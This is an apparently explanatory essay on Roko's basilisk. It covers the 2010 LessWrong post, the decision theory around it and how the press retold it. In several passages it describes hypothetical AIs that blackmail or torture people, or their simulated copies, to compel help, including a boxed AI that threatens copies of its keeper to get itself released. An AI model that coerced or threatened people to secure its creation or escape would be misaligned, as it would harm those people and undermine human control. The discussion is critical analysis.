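# Roko's basilisk and the misreading of it as a future AI reaching back in time

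## What the time-travel version says, and the ideas needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future superintelligent AI that punishes people who foresaw it but did too little to help create it. In a popular telling, the AI reaches back in time to punish them, by visiting, acting on or rewriting the past, and so forces people to build it. The thought experiment is named after Roko, the user who posted the argument in July 2010 to LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, and the basilisk, a mythical reptile whose glance kills.

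Nothing in the 2010 argument travels back in time. As LessWrong's own wiki describes it, people work out today what such an AI would do later, and that expectation pushes them to give money or effort. If the AI ever exists, any punishment would happen in its own present, long after those people gave or kept their money. Most of the replies to Roko focused on a separate question, whether the AI would bother to punish anyone by then.

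### Three meanings of "from the future"

Much of the confusion arises because people say that a threat or an influence comes "from the future", which can mean at least three different things.

The strong meaning is backward causation, in which an effect happens before its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes this from time travel, which, unlike backward causation, involves a causal loop. It also distinguishes influencing the past from changing it, which would mean making something that happened not have happened. Most defenders of backward causation reject the idea of changing the past. They defend the weaker idea that a later event could help make an earlier one what it always was. A retelling in which the AI rewrites history therefore claims more than most of them do.

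The weaker idea has problems too. In 1956 the philosopher Max Black published what became known as the bilking argument. Suppose a magician calls a coin toss a minute before it happens, and the later toss causes the call. Once he has made the call, anyone can pocket the coin or lay it down with the other side up. Then either there is no toss to cause the call, or the result doesn't match it. The usual reply is that this covers only the occasions when somebody interferes, and that the toss might still cause the call on the others.

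Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, discusses a purer case from John Earman. A rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on only if the rocket detects the returning probe. If every part works, the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't fire it. Ismael argues that the setup is not contradictory, because it implies only that something goes wrong every time, such as a wire failing or the probe going astray. So logic alone doesn't rule out backward causation. It is still an extravagant assumption, though, and anyone who adds it to the basilisk needs to explain how it works.

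Retroactive punishment is much more ordinary. A court that jails someone this year for a burglary in 2010 punishes an old act without changing anything that happened in 2010. Every step runs forwards in time, from the burglary to the evidence, the trial and the imprisonment.

People can also act now on a forecast. Someone might pay a bill on Friday to avoid a fine on Monday. Their belief on Friday that they would otherwise be fined caused the payment, though we might loosely say that the fine did. The payment would still have happened if the company had collapsed over the weekend and never fined anybody. If removing a later event leaves earlier behaviour unchanged, the later event didn't cause it.

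Roko's argument combines a forecast with retroactive punishment. The comparison with the bill fails in one respect, because the company printed its terms and posted them, whereas an AI that doesn't exist yet can't send anyone anything. The victim has to work out the threat alone, by modelling the AI's reasoning. Decision theorists had been arguing for forty years about what happens when one agent models another like this, mostly using a puzzle about two boxes.

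### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers a player two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone, or both. If the being predicted that the player would take only the closed box, it put the million in; if it predicted both, it left the box empty. By the time the player chooses, the being has already made its prediction and gone.

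| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes closed box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the predictor is right with probability p, whichever way the player goes. One way to reason is to treat the choice as evidence about the prediction. This is evidential decision theory, and the expected payoffs are:

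- Closed box only: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Taking only the closed box does better on average when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. That is barely better than a coin flip, and an observant friend might predict that well. At p = 0.9, taking only the closed box yields $900,000 on average, against $101,000 for taking both. At p = 0.99, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. The choice doesn't have to affect the box for this to hold, because the predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

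Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best effects, counting only what the act causes. A player who follows it takes both boxes. Let q be the probability that the million is already in the closed box. Taking that box alone is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The player's choice can't alter q, so q is the same in both sums, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The two camps agree about every payoff in the table but disagree about whether the probability of a full box should change when the player considers a different act.

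The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacy with auspiciousness: a good decision aims at a good outcome, not merely at signs of one. The obvious objection to CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer that the game rewards irrationality, and that a player who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

They can also concede, without giving up the theory, that a player does better by becoming the kind of person who takes one box before the predictor looks. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, makes the same observation about a player who can resolve irrevocably in advance. This is precommitment, and it works by ordinary forward causation, because the resolution comes first and causes the predictor to put the million in. The hard case is the player who made no such resolution and now faces the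 boxes.

### Two calculators and a man called Andy

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wanted a rule under which that player takes one box too. He starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose somebody knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and thinks each equally likely. They should put the chance that both screens show 669,186 at a half, rather than the quarter that would be right if the results were independent, like two coin tosses. Inspecting every circuit in both machines beforehand wouldn't change this. The screens will match because both machines do the same calculation, and no signal passes between them.

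The same point can be made with a person in place of the sum. Andy is an uploaded human, a mind running on a computer, so experimenters can copy him. They copy him at seven in the morning, run the copy through the whole game, and fill or empty the closed box according to what the copy picks. Andy chooses at eight. Yudkowsky says the timing prevents Andy from having "any causal effect whatsoever upon box B", the closed box. Yet Andy and his copy must make the same choice, just as the two calculators must give the same answer.

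Under timeless decision theory (TDT), Andy should choose as if he were fixing the output of the computation that he and the copy both run. If the output is "closed box only", the copy gave that answer too, so the closed box contains $1,000,000. If the output is "both", the closed box is empty and Andy gets only $1,000. He therefore takes only the closed box. The predictor doesn't need a perfect copy of Andy. The young Gauss could know that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor might likewise find a shortcut to Andy's answer. Taking one box is still attractive if the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000.

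*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the predictor's "physical act in the past" as a descendant of the player's computation. The computation is more like the product of 678 and 987, which has no date, than an event at eight o'clock, but a hurried reader could easily mistake this for time travel. Yudkowsky warns against picturing even a dateless computation as a thing that reaches into the physical world. His diagrams represent what a reasoner doesn't yet know about the result of a calculation. He leaves out real time machines because he considers them probably impossible, and says he will have to revise that section if someone invents one.

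TDT also doesn't make every correlation a reason to act. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before fifty, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die this way; among everyone else, 8% and 11% do. Gum therefore protects people, even though taking it up is evidence of having the gene. Simple evidential reasoning leads to avoiding gum, while CDT and TDT both lead to chewing it. Unlike the contents of the predictor's box, the gene was not determined by first working out what the person would decide.

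### Playing against a copy

The second standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, has no predictor, so there is little temptation to describe it in terms of time. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version on LessWrong's wiki, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing.

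Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first. A follower of CDT reasons that its own choice can't affect the copy's. If the copy cooperates, defecting brings $15 instead of $10, and if the copy defects, defecting brings $1 instead of nothing. So the player defects, the copy reasons the same way, and each collects $1. A follower of TDT notices that identical reasoners make identical moves. The only possible outcomes are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better.

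Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma against a twin is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's move replacing the closed box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating is good evidence that one's twin cooperates but doesn't cause the twin to do so, so defenders of CDT still recommend defecting. Neither they nor their opponents think a message passes between the players, who can sit in separate rooms and move at the same instant.

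A link like this is called "acausal". The two decisions match because one agent models the other, or because both use the same reasoning, and no signal passes between them. The term doesn't mean that the decisions have no causes or that causation runs backwards. Roko's argument applies such a link across time, with the living human as the predictor and the AI as the player who chooses later.

### Philosophers who do speak of backward causation

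Serious philosophers have discussed Newcomb's problem in nearly the same terms as the time-travel reading, so it would be unfair to treat that reading as pure ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate to the 1970s. George Schlesinger found good arguments on both sides. Don Locke held that backward causation was irrelevant and that the player should take both boxes, and André Gallois thought Locke's arguments misconceived. The same entry allows that a perfect fortune teller might get her knowledge through an information channel running back in time from the player's choice, since nothing in the bare puzzle rules that out.

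Schmidt (1998) makes the most committed case in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*. Other philosophers had called the game incredible or said it could not occur, and Schmidt tried to describe a physically plausible version. His predictors are dwarfs, far smaller than any particle humans can detect, who measure the matter in a player's body so finely that they can compute the player's behaviour a day ahead. They then write a cheque for a million pounds or for nothing. Schmidt argues that the player would naturally and reasonably feel able to influence what the dwarfs had written.

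He takes some of the feeling from a story by Michael Dummett. A chief dances so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt, and he keeps dancing during their two-day journey home, when the hunt is already over. This makes sense to the chief because, in his experience, the men turn out to have been brave when he dances and not when he doesn't.

In Schmidt's story, though, the dwarfs measure, then calculate, then write. The physics is deterministic and runs forwards, and Schmidt deliberately leaves out wormholes and faster-than-light particles. He defends a way of describing the player's experience that treats "causation" as a practical, everyday concept, and he grants that in other senses of the word the story contains no backward causation. A reader could therefore accept his argument and still deny that anything reached into the past.

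The standard answer is that a common source is enough to make the prediction match the choice. The player's beliefs and habits of thought exist before the prediction, and they shape both what the predictor foresees and what the player later does. A falling barometer and a storm go together in the same way, because low pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this way of filling in the story noncontentious, and Yudkowsky's 7 a.m. Andy is a concrete example of it.

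Another reason to keep backward causation out is that it spoils the puzzle. Leslie (1991) observes that there would be no paradox if taking one box were known to cause the earlier prediction. The million would then be an effect of the choice, so a follower of CDT would also take one box. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, likewise write that the prediction needn't even come before the choice, so long as the contents of the box don't causally depend on the choice.

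Bourne and Caddick Bourne reject two arguments about cases with actual time travellers or supernatural foreknowledge. Nikk Effingham argues that in time-travel cases even a follower of CDT should do the equivalent of taking one box, and Huw Price argues that foreknowledge shows CDT itself needs changing. Roko's scenario includes neither time travel nor supernatural foreknowledge. An AI that could reach into the past would not need TDT or anyone's predictions, because it could make its threat directly.

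## The first case: Roko's post of July 2010 and the replies to it

Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010. It followed a post he had written the day before about people who think that preventing existential risks, the disasters that could wipe out humanity, is the most important work in the world. He wrote that they struggle to give the cause everything without neglecting those they love. Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), Yudkowsky's research organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These details come from *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki. Its editors quote the post at length but are hostile to LessWrong, so their quotations are more reliable than their paraphrases.

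### What Roko argued

The AI in the argument is supposed to be benevolent. Roko imagined a singleton, a superintelligent AI with no rival able to check it, guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Such an AI would have a reason to want to exist early, because people it could have saved die every day before it exists. The number is more than 150,000 a day, according to RationalWiki.

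Roko therefore thought that the AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. People who foresaw this would give more, so the AI would arrive sooner.

In Roko's scenario, people who had ignored the subject had nothing to fear and could look forward to "a world of fun and plenty". The same world might be "a living hell" for many of the people trying to reduce existential risk, perhaps the less generous half. Roko thought that giving more out of fear was not safe either, because the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned that way. A threat can only influence people who anticipate it, so they are the ones worth threatening. Roko called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He presented it as a possibility, and also addressed readers who put the chance at only 1%.

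Roko's proposed remedy was to buy a lottery ticket. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. Roko argued that a buyer who had firmly resolved beforehand to give all the winnings to AI research would be keeping their side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, he answered "sure".

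Roko argued that this kind of AI might torture us if we built it, so we should build a different kind, not that people should help build the one he described. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) quotes an exchange from the original comments. One user objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks at SIAI's gates, not more donations. Roko agreed and sided with the mob. He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

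It's a little strange that Roko published the idea, given that he thought it endangered anyone who understood it. A commenter under Bensinger's article suggests in his defence that somebody else would have thought of it eventually, and that raising it early left more time to change the AI's design.

### Living donors or simulated copies

Accounts of the basilisk differ on who suffers. In RationalWiki's paraphrase, the AI might simulate the donors to predict their behaviour, and then punish the simulations to influence the original people. None of the sentences that the editors quote from Roko mentions a copy, so the evidence for copies is RationalWiki's account of the rest of the post. The "living hell" passage puts people of 2010 in the world after the singularity, the point at which a superintelligence takes over the course of events. The natural reading is that donors still alive when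 the AI arrives would suffer in person. Mitchell Porter, another LessWrong user, summarised the idea in the same way, as an AI that "will send you to transhuman hell after the singularity".

An AI that arrives in 2150 can't do anything to a donor who died in 2060 unless it rebuilds that donor's mind on a computer. Even then, the threat works only if the donor cares what happens to the copy. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind is a pattern that could run on other hardware, and that a faithful copy of someone is the same person. Readers who accepted this had a reason to fear for their copies, but anyone who rejects it can ignore the threat, which leaves the AI no reason to make the copy. Copying a dead person is also impractical because, as RationalWiki's editors point out, most of the information needed no longer exists.

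A related idea had appeared on LessWrong that February, in Stuart Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you". The blogger Scott Alexander retells it in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). People have locked a superintelligent AI in a box, where it can only compute and talk. It tells its keeper that it is running a million copies of the keeper, detailed enough to be conscious. In the usual version, it threatens to torture the copies unless the keeper opens the box, and adds that the keeper may be one of them. A keeper who cannot tell, and who counts every copy equally, should put the odds at a million to one in favor of being a copy.

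According to RationalWiki, Roko did not use this argument. That is consistent with its paraphrase, because threatening to hurt someone's copy later is different from telling them that they may already be the copy. A second post by Armstrong, in March 2010, presented acausal blackmail as a consequence of TDT. Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no message sent. RationalWiki also reports that people at SIAI were discussing something like the basilisk by July, so Roko probably didn't invent all of it.

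Armstrong's version may explain the appeal of some of the time-travel talk. If it is combined with Roko's, a person who seems to be living in 2010 could suddenly find a future AI tormenting them. But their "2010" would be a program run after the AI exists, and nothing in the real 2010 would change.

### Alice, Bob and the price of a threat

Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted", which is odd because the AI did not exist in 2010 and could not bind itself then. The way it would make decisions could have the same effect as a precommitment, if people can work that out in advance.

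Later explanations of the argument use two agents who exist at different times. Alice chooses whether to leave a large sum of money for Bob, who will run only after she has chosen. She has his complete source code, which makes him do things she likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice reads the code, believes Bob will act as it specifies, and leaves him the money.

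If Bob followed CDT, Alice would see from his code that she was safe, because by the time he runs, she has either paid or not, and hurting her would take effort and change nothing. TDT seems to give Bob a reason to punish. Alice predicted him by working through his program, so his choice and her prediction are two runs of the same computation, like the two calculators that must show the same product. If the result is "punish people who don't pay", Alice foresaw it and had a reason to pay.

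Every cause here comes before its effect, as it did for the person who paid a bill on Friday to avoid Monday's fine. Alice bases her expectation on the code, and the same code later produces Bob's behaviour.

Some invented numbers show what the AI stands to gain. Suppose that people will build it sooner or later, that a donor's help brings it into being early enough to be worth 100 units to it, and that punishing someone who refused costs it 1. Without a threat nobody helps, and with one 10% do. For each person, a policy of threatening and meaning it is then worth

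0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1.

If people ignore threats, the same policy is worth −1. At these stakes, the policy has a positive expected value as long as more than one person in 101 gives in.

Once the AI exists, each donor has already helped or not, so the AI has either gained the 100 or missed it. If it then punishes someone, it loses 1 and gains nothing. The argument depends on whether the AI would still carry out a policy that made sense only before it existed.

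Adding time travel removes the problem that Roko's argument was meant to solve. An AI that could affect events in 2010 could give its designers the finished code or fund the laboratory, without threatening anyone. Even if it preferred threats, punishing some people would be an ordinary way of causing others to donate, and CDT would allow it.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capitals. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about superintelligent blackmailers "in sufficient detail", because only doing so could give such an AI a motive to carry out its threat. His serious answer was that people should accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought this was obvious, but admitted that nobody could prove it formally until someone worked out TDT better. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough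 to dwell on the blackmailers knew enough about them to be in danger, and wasn't sure that he knew enough himself.

Within four hours he had deleted the post and the discussion under it. In his notice, which RationalWiki's article reproduces, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had already reported that one person at SIAI was having nightmares about the idea. Some commenters had complained that merely reading the post made their punishment more likely.

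Yudkowsky also banned the topic from LessWrong until October 2015, so outsiders had to piece the story together from other sites. Roko deleted his own posts and left the site. He returned briefly in December 2010 to say he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", and put the chance of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

In 2014 Yudkowsky gave a calmer account on Reddit. He wrote that the most obvious obstacle to the basilisk is that a future agent gains nothing by carrying out its threat. Causal decision theory (CDT) supports this point, because punishment can't physically bring about better outcomes earlier: "the future cannot be the cause of the past". He then conceded that this argument was not enough on its own. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and other rivals to CDT allow two agents to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and the same reasoning casts doubt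 on the claim that nobody would ever carry out a threat after the fact. His case against the basilisk therefore relied on further obstacles, mainly how little humans know about any such AI and how easily it could bluff.

He also explained that he deleted the post because he worried that some variant of Roko's argument might work. He considered the whole family of ideas a potential information hazard, meaning information that can harm people by being known or spread, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He had never thought Roko was right about an AI guided by CEV, which in his view would obviously not torture people for failing to help it. Elsewhere he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

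Not everyone believed Yudkowsky. One commenter under Bensinger's article took the outburst of 2010 as evidence of real fear, and another guessed that Yudkowsky gave some workable version of the basilisk a 10% chance. A third would have been surprised if he gave a quick repair of the argument even a 5% chance. The 2010 reply doesn't fully support either view. Yudkowsky wrote that Roko might have given superintelligences an added motive for blackmail, which suggests he didn't think the idea was plain nonsense. But he also doubted that anyone had the knowledge to make it work, which is close to what he said in 2014. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a November 2014 LessWrong thread about a webcomic that had joked about the basilisk, one user wrote that the Reddit explanation had cleared things up and that Yudkowsky should have given it much earlier.

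### The objections, and what remains open

Unlike Alice, who can read Bob's code, Roko's readers had only a few paragraphs about a hypothetical machine. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because without that knowledge the AI's later choice has no connection to what people expected of it.

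*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes a case in which people would have the knowledge. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and a commitment race is a contest to bind oneself before the other side does.) Researchers are studying a simulation of an AI that cares only about paperclips. The simulated AI knows that some civilisations will run it, and it warns them that a similar AI will exist elsewhere, perhaps in another quantum branch, and will one day simulate them in turn. If they haven't made enough paperclips, that other AI will torture them. Switching off the simulation would not help, because the other AI would still exist.

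These researchers can hear the threat and inspect the code behind it, so they are much closer to Alice's position than Roko's readers were. But that is because they ran a superintelligence and listened to it. Their situation is a reason to be careful about doing that, and it gives someone who has only read a forum post very little to worry about.

The other obstacle Yudkowsky stressed is that the AI could bluff. In the example above, a threat that people believe but the AI never carries out is worth 10, and a sincere one is worth 9.1. People can work this out too, so they have little reason to believe the threat. One commenter under Bensinger's article objected that an AI that bluffs would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the argument began with an AI that takes one. The reply was that Newcomb's predictor can't be fooled, by stipulation, whereas a real person guessing what a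 future AI will do is easy to fool. Even an AI that takes one box has no reason to punish anybody if people would have expected the same thing of it whether or not it did. The dispute about bluffing therefore depends on how well humans can predict the AI.

Even if people could predict the AI well, they could still refuse to give in to its threat, as Yudkowsky recommended in 2010. An AI that foresees the refusal has no motive to make the threat, because a threat that never works is worth −1 to the AI. If the AI can't foresee the refusal, RationalWiki's editors argue, its model of the person is too poor to base a threat on or to count as a copy of them.

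The sceptics' critics have their best arguments on this point. One of them observed under Bensinger's article that humans can't reliably bind themselves, and a policy of refusing is only useful if people stick to it. In the example, a threat is worthwhile only if at least one person in 101 gives in. But if an early arrival were worth a million to the AI, because of the lives it could save, about one person in a million giving in would be enough to make threatening everyone worthwhile. An AI that could tell firm refusers from people who would give in would leave the refusers alone, but it would need to know them very well.

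The same critic asked who gets to commit first. Alice can resolve to ignore Bob's threats, but this doesn't help her if Bob has already resolved to ignore her resolutions. Being born earlier doesn't settle who commits first, because Alice may foresee that Bob will punish her anyway and decide that resisting is pointless. Bob may also give up because he foresees that Alice will resist anyway.

Yudkowsky's general answer to commitment races uses the ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to split $10. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so committing to the demand gains them nothing, however early they do it. The rule is attractive, and applied to the basilisk it would mean giving in too rarely for threats to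 be worth making. But nobody has turned it into a complete theory or proved which decision theories are safe from blackmail. That is a real gap in decision theory, though the knowledge required for the basilisk to work is still missing.

The novelist Charles Stross questioned how much any donor could matter. If the AI develops from a simpler program that keeps improving itself, people alive today are only its remote ancestors, and blaming them would be like "punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother". This comparison misses Roko's argument, in which punishment is meant to deter rather than to assign blame. Stross's doubt about donors' influence still somewhat weakens the argument, because an AI has little reason to threaten people whose help would hardly have made a difference.

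Finally, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aim. If an AI that punishes people who donate is as likely and as cruel as one that punishes people who don't, the two threats cancel out. Commenters have since imagined other rivals, including one that promises great rewards for a payment of one cent and one that rewards people and never punishes them.

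A defender of the argument could reply that these AIs aren't equally likely, since people are trying to build benevolent AI and hardly anyone is trying to build one that hates its donors. This reply works only if benevolent AIs are likely to punish people who gave too little, which is the point in dispute. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite, has long faced the same objection, since some other god might punish belief of that kind. According to RationalWiki's article, Roko made the comparison himself in 2020 and agreed that his argument has the same flaw.

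## The second case: how wikis and magazines retold a deleted post

After Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject, people who had heard rumours about it mostly ended up at RationalWiki. The site already had a page on LessWrong, which *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 4 May 2010, eleven weeks before Roko posted. RationalWiki's editors mentioned the basilisk there, and since hardly anyone else was discussing it in public, distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help. The editors responded by writing a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, which includes a section of advice for people frightened by the idea.

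This history probably affected the editors' sense of how many people believed the argument, because the readers who wrote to them were the frightened ones. LessWrong's moderators made this worse by removing discussions across the site that, by RationalWiki's account, were generally full of counterarguments. Outsiders could see that many comments had been deleted but couldn't read the rebuttals in them.

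For some months, people called the story "the Forbidden Post". The LessWrong user cousin_it first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and it only started trending on Google in late 2012.

David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator who also edited RationalWiki, did much of the later work on the article. According to tracingwoodgrains, in *Reliable Sources*, Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010, soon predicted that the affair would be "in every history of the site forever", and edited the basilisk article hundreds of times from early 2013. The essay is an attack on Gerard, and tracingwoodgrains admits to strong opinions about him, but wikis keep a public record of edits, so the edit count is easy to check.

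The essay also summarizes the thought experiment imprecisely, saying that a superintelligence might "retroactively blackmail" people who did too little. A threat only works if the victim expects it before deciding what to do, so retroactive blackmail, taken literally, would need backward causation. RationalWiki's editors wrote "retroactively punish", which does not need backward causation.

### "Reaching back" on RationalWiki

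The March 2021 version of the article opened with an all-powerful AI "from the future" that might retroactively punish people who did not help bring it about. A few paragraphs later, it described the AI as preventing existential risk most effectively by "reaching back" into its past to punish people who gave too little. Anyone who stopped reading there could easily have thought the idea involved time travel.

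Taken as a whole, though, the article has the order of events right. The editors put "reaching back" in quotation marks, and their next paragraph explains what they meant. The AI and the person it punishes "need have no causal interaction". The person may have died centuries earlier, and the AI would punish a simulated copy. Further down, they describe the AI recreating people from the distant past, long after the acts or omissions it is punishing. They also call the punishment, which lies in our future, a deterrent in our present.

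If anything, the phrase "no causal interaction" overcorrects. A donor's money is meant to make the AI arrive sooner, which is ordinary causation from the donor to the AI. Only causation from the AI back to the donor is missing. The editors go further and place the AI and its victims in "possible universes that cannot interact", which would make donating pointless.

That description does fit another example in the article, from the LessWrong user Mitchell Porter. Egbert is an AI that will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley, a science fiction writer. The two never meet. Tom happens to have imagined an AI with exactly Egbert's properties, and Egbert has chosen to simulate a possible human with Tom's. Porter wanted to show how odd it would be for Tom to take the daydream seriously enough to buy the books. It doesn't matter whether Egbert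 lives before Tom, after him or at the same time. But Roko's AI would exist in the donors' future, perhaps within their lifetimes, so the article treats two cases that work differently as if they were the same.

RationalWiki's account included simulated copies by mid-2014. On 15 June that year, a user of the community site MetaFilter posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which repeats several of RationalWiki's sentences almost word for word. One describes LessWrong users trying to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI "can't reconstruct a copy of them to torture".

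The MetaFilter user then warned readers that the post might have put "(a perfect future simulation of) you" in danger of eternal torture. The parenthesis means that the AI would torture a copy of you in the future. It is easy to skip, and readers who do so will think the AI would torture them personally. If they expect to be dead by then, they will wonder how it could reach them. Time travel is an obvious answer for anyone who hasn't heard of the copies.

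### Slate, Business Insider and Outer Places

A month later, on 17 July 2014, David Auerbach brought the story to a much larger audience with "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", an article in the online magazine Slate. Later writers mostly repeated his comments about the people involved. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger quoted Auerbach's description of LessWrong users as "freaked out" and his suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". RationalWiki's editors quoted Auerbach's remark that he worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have transcended conventional morality.

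None of these lines makes clear whether the threat runs forward or backward in time. However, Wikipedia's editors cite Auerbach's article, together with LessWrong's wiki, for the statement that the AI cannot causally affect people in the present, so at least some people who used his article did not take it to describe time travel. It is harder to guess what a reader would conclude from the title alone, which emphasizes terror without indicating how the threat works.

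Bensinger also quotes one line each from Business Insider and Outer Places. Business Insider warned readers to help the robots improve the world, because "if the robots find out you didn't help", they will kill you. This is crude, but it gets the order of events right, since people fail to help before the robots find out and kill them. However, it omits a condition essential to Roko's argument, that the victims must have known about the AI in advance.

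According to Outer Places, Roko wanted everyone to work on placating "an omnipotent AI". This account doesn't include time travel either, but the word "omnipotent" makes the misreading easier. Roko's singleton had no rival able to check it, which is much less than being able to do anything. An AI that could do anything might be able to alter the past, so a reader who takes the word literally has no reason to rule that out. RationalWiki's "all-powerful" can be read the same way.

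### Bensinger's correction

In November 2014, LessWrong users discussed a webcomic's basilisk joke in a thread titled *Todays xkcd*. One user noted that RationalWiki's page was firmly at the top of Google's results and suggested a page explaining what LessWrong's members actually thought. The site got such a page in October 2015, when it lifted the ban, and Bensinger published his list of misconceptions to go with it.

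Bensinger begins by noting that other users promptly rejected Roko's main points. A post's appearance on LessWrong did not imply approval, since anyone with a few points from other users' votes could post there. He complains that Auerbach called the users freaked out without asking how many of them, if any, believed in the basilisk. LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, also reports that users broadly rejected the argument. Bensinger blames much of the confusion on the ban, which for years gave users little chance to explain themselves.

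Bensinger also says the retellings got the purpose of the argument wrong. Someone who accepts that such an AI would punish people can either start paying or decide not to build it. Roko concluded that it shouldn't be built, but in the retellings he concluded that people should pay. Bensinger thinks this matters because it makes a blog that once hosted a bad argument look like an organisation that used the argument to extort money.

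He is right about Roko's conclusion, but his claim that "the opposite is true" is slightly oversimplified. Roko meant the lottery ticket to spare donors from punishment in the meantime. A journalist who concluded from that part that Roko was recommending appeasement had misunderstood the post as a whole, but hadn't invented the idea.

Bensinger suspects that the mistake about purpose spread by copying. In 2015 RationalWiki's introduction called the basilisk "an argument used" to suggest that people adopt certain beliefs about the singularity or even donate money. Bensinger objected that nobody ever cited an example of someone using it that way. He tentatively suggests that other sites picked up the claim from RationalWiki and repeated it as fact. He calls this "citogenesis", the process by which an unsupported wiki claim gains authority as other publications repeat it. By March 2021 the introduction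 no longer said that anyone had "used" the argument, and instead said only that the basilisk resembles Pascal's wager in suggesting that people weigh punishment against reward and act accordingly.

The two lines Bensinger quotes from the press are weaker evidence of copying than the MetaFilter post. They share RationalWiki's mistake but not its phrasing, and two journalists could have made the same mistake independently. Bensinger mentions the temptation to interpret a strange idea as the most similar religious one, and that is very easy to do with a story about an all-powerful being that punishes people who don't serve it.

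His remaining complaint is that the coverage's jokey tone could leave readers thinking that only forum users care about problems like Newcomb's, when academic philosophers still disagree about them.

Bensinger doesn't mention time travel in his list. He wrote it to correct outsiders' mistakes, so the omission is some evidence, though fairly weak, that the time-travel version was not yet prominent in 2015. He was mainly defending LessWrong's reputation, and confusion about causation harmed the site much less than a charge of extortion.

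### How many people were frightened

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey allows a rough test of Bensinger's claim about numbers. It asked, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" RationalWiki's article gives the counts:

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |
| Yes, though they worry about everything anyway | 189 | 11.8% |
| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |

Even if all 142 people who gave a plain yes had accepted the whole argument, they would be about one in eleven respondents. The true share of believers was probably much smaller, because the question was about anxiety, not belief. RationalWiki's editors describe people who suffered serious distress even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

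However, 331 people, about a fifth of the total, reported at least some anxiety, too many to dismiss frightened readers as an invention of the press. The idea also had at least one prominent believer. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, told fellow members of a far-right internet movement in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously".

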